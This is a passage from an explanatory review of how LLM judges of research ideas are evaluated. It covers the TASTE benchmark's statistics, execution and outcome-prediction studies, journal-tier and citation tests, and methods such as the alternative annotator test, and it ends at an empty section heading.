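The team next looked for pairs with a clear winner. They kept a pair if one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

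To get enough pairs, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. Each researcher rated about 54 proposals, which gave roughly 14,000 cases where one person had scored both proposals in a pair. Only 166 of these passed the confidence and score-gap filters. At least one of the same four proposals appeared in 114 of those, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

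Requiring a score gap of two points instead of one raised agreement. For strong-confidence judgments after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, although only 18 comparisons were left, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions.

Human agreement on the final 92 pairs was hard to measure because 74 of them combine proposals from different questions, and often no held-out rater had scored both. The team therefore used a "held-out score comparison". For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of its two held-out raters, then checked whether the proposal the original researcher preferred had the higher score. Agreement was 77.4% on 85 pairs, excluding seven ties. Counting the ties as half right would lower it to 75%.

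The method can make raters appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose a strict rater gives proposal X a 2 and would have given Y a 1, while a generous rater gives Y a 3 and would have given X a 4. Both would prefer X, but comparing the 2 with the 3 makes Y the winner. Baig and colleagues also report a more common measure, which avoids this problem by counting only pairs in which the same held-out rater scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 73% to 93%, so the two estimates are compatible.

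A judge could score higher than either figure. If everyone were equally accurate, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher picks the consensus choice 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 87%. The filtered answers are probably more accurate than the held-out scores, which would raise a perfect judge's score above 87%.

### Scores that look like guessing

The models received the researchers' rating guidelines and predicted which of two proposals the original researcher had scored higher. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders of the pair, and over versions with and without the questions that had inspired the proposals.

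A model that guesses at random on 92 independent pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, because its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 percentage points. All 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost the same as the 5.2 expected from guessing. Fable 5 came first at 60%, which is about what the best of 19 guessing models would score on average. Kimi K3 followed at 59%, while Claude Opus 5 got 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%.

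Fable 5 may still have some real skill. Its score rose from 48% with low reasoning effort to 60% with the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But both tests use the same 92 answers, and 12 points is only about 11 pairs. Changing the prompt affected Opus 5 nearly as much. When the team asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

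Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the low scores. Even on the 63 pairs where the held-out raters mostly supported the original researcher, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE even though, as Baig and colleagues point out, both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the results are weak evidence about which model is the better judge.

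### Four proposals in 40 pairs

The true margin of error is wider than ten points, because the pairs aren't independent. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four appear ten times each. A judge that underrates one of those four could get ten pairs wrong, which would lower its score by 11 percentage points.

Suppose a judge's results on any two pairs that share one of these four proposals have a correlation of 0.3. For 92 independent guesses, the variance in the number of correct answers is 0.25 × 92, or 23. The repeated proposals add 0.25 × 4 × 10 × 9 × 0.3, or 27, bringing the variance to 50. The standard error of the judge's accuracy rises from 5.2 to 7.7 percentage points and the 95% margin from about 10 to 15 points, as if the test had only 42 independent pairs. The other 46 proposals appear in about three pairs each on average, which adds a little more variance.

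Claude Haiku 4.5's score depends heavily on the four repeated proposals. It scored 56% on the full test but 40% on the 52 pairs without them, so it must have been right on about 77% of the pairs that included them. On the same 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and human agreement was about 70%. The eight-point gap is only about four pairs, so the evidence that researchers beat the best model is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

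The answers also come mostly from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. A model could do poorly on TASTE partly because it doesn't share their tastes, although the held-out raters usually agreed with their choices.

### Where the models went wrong

Changing the order of the proposals changed the most affected model's stated probabilities by 25 points on average. Some of the change was noise, since asking that model again in the same order moved its answers by 16 points. Fable 5's answers moved by only 4 points in either case.

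The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it. Under the guidelines, raters were supposed to judge proposals on their merits, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it got 69% of the different-question pairs right, but only 31% of the same-question pairs.

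Nearly all the models did poorly on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 of them. The models averaged 33%, which is low enough to suggest a shared preference for the wrong proposal. Hiding the question raised the average to 47%, which is close to chance but no better.

In another test, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers on novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. Always choosing the proposal that a model picked as more novel would probably have matched about two-thirds of the researchers' choices, more than the models' overall choices did. This would need to be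 confirmed on new pairs, because the pattern was found in these same answers.

### Did the models get a fair chance?

Some readers of the study objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their scores, while the models couldn't. One author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. But the author argued that a capable reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time more efficiently than a simple script that imitates a discussion, and cited Fable 5's improvement with more effort.

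The objection has some force, because people did much worse before they talked. For strong-confidence judgments with a two-point gap, agreement on proposals from different questions was 59% before discussion, about the same as Fable 5's score. However, that figure comes from different pairs with noisier answers. Discussion also might not help the models, since it brought the eight AI reviewers in Wei and colleagues' study no closer to human ratings.

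Another reader objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals independently and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models couldn't search the web. TASTE therefore compares quick judgments, and both people and models might do better if they could look up earlier work.

### Clear cases and ordinary ones

The filters made the human ratings consistent enough to use by removing more than 99% of the possible pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues made a similar choice when they kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty. A test like this can reveal a judge that fails on clear cases, but it can't show how well a successful judge would do on ordinary proposals, where the researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time. If that figure is accurate, even a perfect judge would match an individual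 researcher's choice only about 62% of the time.

The estimate of human agreement may also be somewhat too high, because the team chose its filters after seeing how they affected agreement in the same data. It also left out ratings for another 24 questions, partly because agreement on those was much lower. There were other reasons to treat those questions separately, since their proposals came from a slightly different process and only four researchers rated them.

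Unfiltered ratings can be useless for comparing systems. In a separate exercise, researchers compared the generated proposals with human-written ones and with proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote without the elaborate selection process, but they didn't rate their confidence or discuss their judgments. The generated proposals won about half the time against both. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, since the researchers agreed with each other only about 50% of the time.

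A low score on TASTE doesn't necessarily mean a model has poor research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids human ratings by measuring what models achieve when they design a series of experiments on a fixed problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the test has only eight tasks, and models could learn from each experiment before designing the next, which a judge ranking untested proposals can't do.

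## Do the rankings predict which ideas succeed?

Human raters can agree with each other and still favor the wrong ideas. To check, researchers need to know what happened to the ideas afterwards, such as whether an experiment worked, which journal published the paper or how many people cited it. These outcomes can also show whether a model or a human panel was closer when the two disagree. But every outcome depends on more than the idea, so any of these tests can mislead.

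### Turning 43 ideas into projects

The most direct test is to carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas from their 2024 study, in which reviewers had scored AI-generated ideas higher than human ones. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from that researcher's preferred topics. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews without knowing which ideas had come from AI.

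The table shows the average scores out of 10, before and after.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four criteria, and each difference is statistically significant. Some of the fall in overall scores may reflect tougher standards for finished papers, or the drift in people's scores that the Duke study found. Either should affect both groups, so the human ideas serve as a control. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas, so 1.35 points of the fall are specific to the AI ideas.

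The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but it remains uncertain whether the human ideas were actually better. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on every criterion, though none of the final differences is statistically significant when each project counts once. Most become significant when every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

### Why the first ratings were too high

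Before the experiments were run, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some wrote that they were assuming it would. They scored the AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 4.13 after the experiments, but their scores for the human ideas were about right on average. General optimism therefore can't explain why they overrated the AI ideas. Nearly all reviewers who read the results discussed performance, and many also pointed out missing comparisons, poorly chosen metrics or heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

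Some AI ideas required studies that were too expensive to run. For six of them, the researchers replaced human evaluation of a model's output with automatic scoring. One of the six had proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages, which a first-round reviewer thought could be a major contribution. A reviewer of the finished project criticized the lack of human evaluation. But leaving out all six ideas hardly changes the results, so these substitutions explain little of the fall in scores.

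The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. Yet changes in a project's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score. Reviewers may have found the ideas more ordinary once they saw the details, or a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of everything else. So the second set of scores also partly reflects the reviewers' taste. The effectiveness score is probably the best measure of the outcome, since reviewers had to base it on how the method performed against established alternatives.

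### Could the first ratings pick out the better ideas?

The first ratings gave almost no help in predicting which ideas from the same source would do best. The correlation between an idea's overall score and its project's overall score was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement scores, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32. With so few projects, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Pooling the two overall-score correlations gives about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.33.

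Noise would have kept the correlation low even if the first reviewers had judged the ideas well. They disagreed so much that even a perfect measure of each project's worth would correlate at only about 0.46 with their average scores. The project reviews were also noisy, and if one such review has a reliability of 0.30, the highest expected correlation falls to about 0.37, just above the top of the confidence interval. The first reviewers therefore probably missed something that mattered later, but 43 projects are too few to show that their ratings were worthless.

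These results make the reviewers' first ratings a doubtful standard for testing an LLM judge. A judge that matched them perfectly would have overrated the AI ideas by as much as the reviewers did. A judge that scored those ideas lower would have agreed less with the reviewers but might have been more accurate.

Execution is also an imperfect standard, because the result depends on who does the work. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, makes this objection to execution tests in general. In the execution study, the people who carried out AI ideas had more citations than the others (a median of 118 against 36) but spent fewer hours on the work (an average of 94 against 113). Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the overall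 result. But only one person carried out each idea, and a good idea could have failed because of who that was. All the ideas were also for new ways of prompting language models, which are unusually quick to test.

### Predicting which method wins

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used published results to avoid the expense of running experiments. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included a method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The team trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing earlier papers.

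Twenty-five NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), a gap that could be due to chance. Picking the most accurate researcher on each topic after seeing the answers raised the human score only to 60.0%. On the full test set, the trained system scored 77.0%, which is far too high to be due to chance.

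The researchers agreed with the majority vote 75.1% of the time. Because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, even five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. A rate of 75.1% is about what we would expect if each researcher picked the consensus choice 70% of the time. The researchers therefore seem to have shared some beliefs about what makes a method work, but following those beliefs predicted the better method no more accurately than flipping a coin. One of the beliefs may have been that sophisticated mathematics helps. In a set of pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, the researchers often chose that method, but the trained system did not.

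The trained system also had weaknesses of this kind, but they were milder. Wen and colleagues used a language model to suggest features that might affect the system's predictions, such as how specialized a method was, and kept 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. One that changed its answer with the order on 30% of the pairs and was right on 71% of the rest would score about 50%. The untrained models may therefore have had some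 predictive ability that their sensitivity to order concealed. The same rule applied to the trained system but not to the people, so the system's advantage over them may be larger than it appears.

Published results are also biased, because researchers choose which methods to compare theirs with and seldom publish methods that failed. One test avoided this bias by using ideas from the Stanford project that researchers had carried out but not yet published. The system compared new ideas with their baselines in 33 cases and was right in 21 (63.6%). The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 80%, so the result is encouraging but still compatible with guessing.

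A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained small models on results from public leaderboards, and these matched or outperformed leading general models. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't yet shown how much such a model would help people choose among new ideas.

### Learning from journals

Most fields have no leaderboards. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) instead measured an idea's success by the prestige of the journal that published it. The study reduced 120 recent management articles, 30 from each of four journal tiers, to pitches that gave the research question and theory but no methods or results. Judges had to name the tier of each pitch, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

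| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority of the editors and board members, ties excluded | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on publication decisions | 59.2% |

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on 4,479 other management pitches labeled with their journals' tiers. The majority vote of a panel of junior researchers scored 40.8%, almost the same as the editors' majority vote. Each pitch had about 21 junior ratings and only three from editors, so the larger panel apparently couldn't make up for its members' lack of knowledge.

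The 31.1% figure understates how well the ordinary models rank pitches. Six of the 11 models never chose the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches from different tiers and asked which was better, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time, although it had named the correct tier only 38.8% of the time in the four-label test. Training GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy on these pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%, a smaller gain than the 20 or 30 points suggested by the four-label test.

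It is less clear what the models learned from training. The training and test articles came from the same 19 journals, so a model could have learned which topics and theories each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue that the models did not rely on superficial cues, because untrained models scored near chance. But untrained models had no opportunity to learn which cues go with which tier in this test. The management-trained models averaged only 32–38% in seven other social sciences, so much of what they had learned was specific to management. In psychology, a model trained on that field's own journals reached 85.5%. Given how often reviewers disagree, it seems unlikely that a model could reach that score from a short pitch by judging quality alone. Testing the models on journals left out of training would help show how much they rely on each journal's publishing patterns.

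Even a model that learned no superficial cues would have learned the tastes of editors and reviewers. If they undervalue unusual work, good unusual ideas will end up in lower-tier journals, the model will learn to rate such ideas low, and those ratings will count as correct on the test. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat journal tier as a stand-in for a field's judgment, not as a measure of merit. A journal's decision also depends on the methods, results and writing, none of which the judges saw.

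### A good judge can disagree with the panel

The same study shows that agreement with experts may reveal little about how well a judge predicts outcomes. On the 89 pitches where the experts' votes produced a clear winner, Gong and colleagues compared the experts with the averaged predictions of two trained models.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models right | 24 | 32 |
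| Trained models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The trained models were right on 65% of the pitches that the experts got right and 62% of those that the experts got wrong, so their accuracy had almost nothing to do with whether the experts were right. The models and the experts chose the same tier for at most 44 of the 89 pitches, the 24 that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong. A researcher who tested these models only by their agreement with the experts would probably have rejected them, even though they predicted the outcome 63% of the time, compared with 42% for the experts.

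A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a panel's scores correlate at 0.2 with the outcome and judge A's scores correlate at 0.6 with it. If the two sets of scores are related only through the outcome, their correlation with each other is the product, 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Judge B instead imitates the panel. Its scores correlate at 0.6 with the panel's and contain no other information about the outcome, so by the same rule they correlate at 0.12 with the outcome. Judge B would therefore beat A on agreement with the panel, 0.6 to 0.12, even though A predicts the outcome better by the same margin.

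A judge that scored ideas at random would also disagree with the panel, so poor agreement isn't evidence of a good judge. In this study, the outcome was itself a series of decisions by editors and reviewers. The trained models predicted the journals' collective decisions better than a few editors did, but they may not have been better at recognizing good ideas.

### Learning from citations

Citations come from a much larger group than a journal's reviewers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and the difference of 11 pairs could easily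 be chance.

The trained model also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs of ICLR submissions, up from 76.8% before training, even though it hadn't trained on review scores. This suggests that papers earn citations and high review scores for some of the same reasons. The model may have made its picks by recognizing famous authors' work or popular topics, so Tong and colleagues also tested it on pairs linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

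(The trained judges differ on whether reasoning helps. Training GPT-4.1 to explain its predictions left it at 48.0% in Wen's study, and the management models did worse when they learned to reason first. The citation model reasoned before every answer and still improved a lot.)

Still, citation counts depend partly on fashion. A modest paper in a booming area can get more citations than an excellent paper in a quiet one because more people are writing papers that might cite it. Matching pairs by topic reduces this advantage but can't remove it, since some approaches within a topic are more fashionable than others. Tong and colleagues also note that important work sometimes goes uncited for years. And their judges read abstracts of finished papers, which often mention the results, so the task is easier than judging an idea without results.

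However, *TastyBench*, an early-stage project on measuring research taste, found that leading models were bad at predicting from short summaries which papers gained citations fastest. It tested them on 38 papers about reinforcement learning for language models, all of which already had at least 20 citations. The two results are compatible, because the models in *TastyBench* had to separate fairly successful papers from very successful ones within one narrow area, while the other test contained only pairs with a large gap. *TastyBench* also suggests that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

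*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 ideas generated by Llama 3.3 70B, half of them written with the help of papers from before June 2023. Jiang searched 27,589 later papers for close matches and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most successful match, giving zero to ideas with no match. The ideas written with the help of earlier papers averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, but an LLM judge gave the two groups almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with that help, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower on Jiang's measure, with a correlation of −0.29.

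Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some probably do, but the scoring makes a negative correlation likely even for a good judge, because a truly original idea is less likely to resemble anything published in the next 30 months and so more likely to score zero. Llama's training data also ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff for the papers it could consult. Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin, but they make the results less reliable, because Llama may have memorized some of the "future" papers that its ideas later matched.

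### Ideas that nobody tried

When a panel rejects an idea, the project usually goes unfunded, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. Tests based on published papers also leave out rejected work, since even the lowest tier in the management study contained only articles that a journal had accepted.

This makes it especially hard to test a judge that disagrees with the panel. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and supports the panel's top 20. If an LLM judge's top 20 includes only five of those, the funder will learn how those five turned out, but not whether the other 15 would have succeeded. If the judge had chosen the same 20 as the panel, the funder would have results for all of them.

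Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so ideas with low initial scores also had a chance to succeed. Getting results for 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of work. But the AI ideas in the 2024 study were a small selection from thousands of rough ones, and nobody carried out the rest.

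## How should a judge be tested, and what can it then be used for?

Few teams have the resources to carry out dozens of ideas to see which succeed, so most will have to test an LLM judge mainly against human judgments. The best test depends on what they plan to do with the ranking, because a judge that can safely discard weak ideas may still be poor at picking the best one.

### Setting up the test

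Before collecting any ratings, the team should write down what decision it will use the judge for. If it wants to throw out half its ideas, it should measure how many of the panel's favorites the judge ranks in the lower half. If it wants to know which of two systems generates better ideas, it should check whether the judge favors one system more than people do. An overall correlation between the judge's ratings and the panel's would not show either of these things.

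The judge should be tested on a random sample of ideas from the system that the team will use. A sample of only the ideas it ranked highest would leave out any good ideas it rejected, and a sample that mixes two sources may only test whether the judge can tell the sources apart. At least three people should rate each idea without discussing it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that collecting three ratings per item instead of one did more to identify good judges than switching to a better measure of agreement.

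The same people should rate a random sample of the ideas again a few weeks later, to show how much of their disagreement is noise rather than settled opinion.

The team needs to compare the judge and a held-out rater against the same target. If four people rated every idea, the team can average three people's scores and correlate the judge's scores and the fourth person's scores separately with that average. It then repeats this with each person held out in turn.

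The team should also write several versions of the prompt in advance, show any pairs of ideas in both orders, and report the results for every version. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could replace a human rater on 20 sets of items, such as restaurant reviews and news summaries. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when only each model's best prompt counted. Some of that increase is probably luck, since a model with several attempts has more chances to pass. A team that uses the human ratings to choose a prompt therefore needs to run the final test on ideas it didn't use to make that choice.

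The results should show how often the judge and the raters agreed, tied and contradicted each other, with a confidence interval for each figure. If the team calculates the intervals by resampling, it should resample ideas rather than pairs, because one idea can appear in many pairs.

If there is money to carry out some of the ideas, the most informative ones to try are those that the judge and the panel ranked very differently. The team should pick at random among these, including ideas the panel disliked.

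### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a judge really agrees with people 68% of the time and people agree with each other 58% of the time, as in the test with ten pairs of research reports. The usual formula for the number of comparisons in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.68 and p₂ = 0.58, n is 7.84 × 0.461/0.01, so the team would need about 360 independent comparisons between the judge and a person, and another 360 between two people. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many.

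Testing the judge and the held-out rater on the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed, because a hard pair lowers both scores and its effect on the difference between them partly cancels out. If their successes have a correlation of 0.3, about 250 pairs are enough. Reusing ideas across pairs increases the number needed. The 92 pairs in TASTE carried about as much information as 42 independent ones. At that rate, matching 360 independent pairs would take nearly 800.

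### Splitting items by human agreement

An early proposal for handling disagreement was to report a judge's results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed why one overall figure can mislead. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer matches one of them, so even a random judge has 50% agreement with people, higher than the 0% agreement between the people themselves.

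In one dataset, five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Across all items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer and the human majority, so the model seemed as good as a person overall. But it did worse than people on the items where all five agreed, with an alpha of 0.83 compared with 1.00 between people, and looked better on the items where fewer than four agreed, with 0.37 compared with 0.04.

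The split is useful, but the 1.00 is guaranteed because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for unanimity. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with the other five, so the model's true shortfall is smaller than 0.17. A fair test would use some raters to sort the items and compare the model with a held-out rater. With ideas, the high-agreement group may also be small and consist largely of poor ideas, since people agree more readily about those. It would then mainly test whether the judge can screen out poor ideas.

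### The alternative annotator test

Instead of comparing two agreement figures by eye, researchers can use a formal test of whether a judge could replace a rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that works as follows for numerical scores:

1. Leave out one rater, say Cleo from the made-up panel of Ana, Ben and Cleo.
2. For each idea, measure how far Cleo's score is from the remaining raters' scores, using the root mean square of the differences. Do the same for the judge's score.
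3. Calculate the share of ideas on which the judge is at least as close as Cleo, and the share on which Cleo is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts toward both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Cleo's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

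The allowance accounts for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, with smaller values when the raters disagree a lot. At 0.2, a judge can pass even if the experts are closer to one another somewhat more often than the judge is to them.

The recommended sample is at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Testing a judge on ideas may require more items, because judges and raters tie less often on a long scale. A judge that was exactly as good as an expert and never tied with them would need about 155 ideas to have an 80% chance of winning against that expert at ε = 0.2, even before the correction.

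The test assumes that the other raters' collective opinion is the right target. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for this test gives every idea the panel's mean score. Idea C, which may already have been patented, got a 3 from Ana, a 5 from Ben and a 1 from Cleo. A judge that gave C the mean score of 3 would tie with Ana and win against Ben and Cleo, but a judge that found the patent and gave C a 1 would lose to Ana.

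A worse problem is that when raters are noisy, a useless judge that gives every idea the same, average score can pass the test. In the earlier example, the ideas' true values have a variance of 3 and each person's noise has a variance of 7. This judge's squared distance from the mean of two raters averages 3 + 3.5, or 6.5, while a held-out rater's averages 7 + 3.5, or 10.5. If the true values and the noise are normally distributed, the judge will be closer than the held-out rater on 58% of ideas, and with 100 ideas and ε = 0.2 it will nearly always pass. It has the advantage whenever a single rater's reliability is below 0.5, which is true of most panels that rate ideas or proposals.

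Calderon and colleagues found something similar in real data. For one criterion in a set of news summaries, 89% of the human scores were 5s. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed on that criterion although its overall correlation with the raters was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores, and converting scores to ranks when only the order matters. Using ranks stops a judge from passing by giving almost everything the same score, but only if the researcher breaks the judge's ties at random. Reporting a correlation next to the test result would also show when a judge can't tell ideas apart.

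### A version for changing panels

The original test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is hard to arrange when each expert has time for only a few proposals. Omar and colleagues' test doesn't require this. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if alpha reliably falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the alpha among people. If alpha is 0.30 among people, it has to stay above 0.23 when the judge is included.

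The judge that gives every idea the average score fails this version of the test. With the variances above, adding that judge would lower alpha from 0.30 to about 0.15. The test also did well on a set of images with known labels. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test doesn't work when human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The NIH reviewers' alpha was 0.08 before discussion, too low for a meaningful test. A judge also tends to pass if it follows the larger of two camps of raters or shares the raters' mistakes.

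### When more than one rating is reasonable

Both tests treat each rating as the rater's one true answer. But a rater who calls an idea "novel" might have accepted "not novel" too, and picked one only because the form required it. Guerdan and colleagues call a task like this indeterminate. They distinguish forced-choice ratings, where people pick one option, from response sets, where people mark every option they consider reasonable.

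In their model, raters start with a set of options they would endorse after careful thought, sometimes make errors in reporting it, and then pick one option from the set. In matrix form:

forced choices = F × E × response sets

E contains the probability of each error, and F contains the probability of picking each option from a given set. Suppose 40% of raters consider only "novel" reasonable, 20% consider only "not novel" reasonable, 40% consider both reasonable, and nobody makes errors. If the raters who consider both reasonable pick "novel" a quarter of the time, 50% of all raters will choose it (0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40). A judge with the same views that always picks "novel" when it considers both reasonable will choose it 80% of the time. The judge and the raters seem to disagree about novelty, but they differ only in how they choose when they consider both answers reasonable.

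Researchers cannot infer raters' underlying views from the forced choices either. A panel split evenly between people who are sure of "novel" and people who are sure of "not novel" would also produce 50%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the form has an option for every combination of answers that raters might endorse, such as "could be either".

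An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) used online comments that people had rated for toxicity to illustrate how the standard method can select a worse judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority vote best among five models. But suppose 30% of the ratings that said "not toxic" or "hard to say" came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". Claude would then make the same keep-or-remove decision as people on 55% of comments, and Mistral Small on 84%, so Claude would be about 34% less consistent with people. The 30% is an assumption, because nobody had asked the raters whether they would accept another answer. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that the standard method can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

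Raters could give each idea a score and a range, such as "5, but anything from 4 to 7 is defensible". This may be the most honest way to rate an untested idea. However, if most raters accept anything from 3 to 6, a judge that gives every idea a 5 will fall within their ranges without ranking anything. The model also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is wrong when only one of them knows about a relevant patent.

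Guerdan and colleagues also separate two checks that matter for different uses: how often the judge and people make the same decision about an item, and whether they accept the same share of items overall. If people reject 30 ideas out of 100 and the judge rejects 30 different ones, the shares match but the decisions match on only 40 ideas. Elangovan and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between the two checks in 38 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often than Claude did (61% to 50%), but Claude's estimate of how often one chatbot won was closer to the human figure (off by 8 points, compared with 21 for GPT-4).

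### Whose standard should the judge match?

When experts hold different standards, their average may describe a compromise that none of them wants. A team then has three better targets.

If experts agree on how original and how feasible the ideas are but weigh those qualities differently, a team can test the judge on each criterion separately and set the weights itself. A judge may also be reliable on only some criteria. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, every model tested passed when judging the color of skin lesions, but the models struggled with the lesions' shape.

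Matching the spread of ratings makes sense if the team wants to find ideas that divide people. Elangovan and colleagues group items by their median human rating and compare the distributions of human and model ratings within each group using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. But a judge could match the distribution while giving the 1s and 5s to the wrong ideas, so the team also has to check individual ideas. The stricter version of Omar and colleagues' test fails a judge that makes a panel noticeably more unanimous.

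The third target is a named person, such as the head of the lab that will do the work. The single-expert version of Calderon and colleagues' test measures whether the judge predicts that expert's ratings better than other people do, though a judge can pass easily if those people are poorly qualified. The expert's own consistency limits how closely any judge can match their scores. If the expert's repeated scores correlate at between 0.59 and 0.74, as in the Duke study, even a judge that perfectly predicted the expert's settled opinions would correlate with a single set of scores at only 0.77 to 0.86.

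### Discarding the weakest ideas

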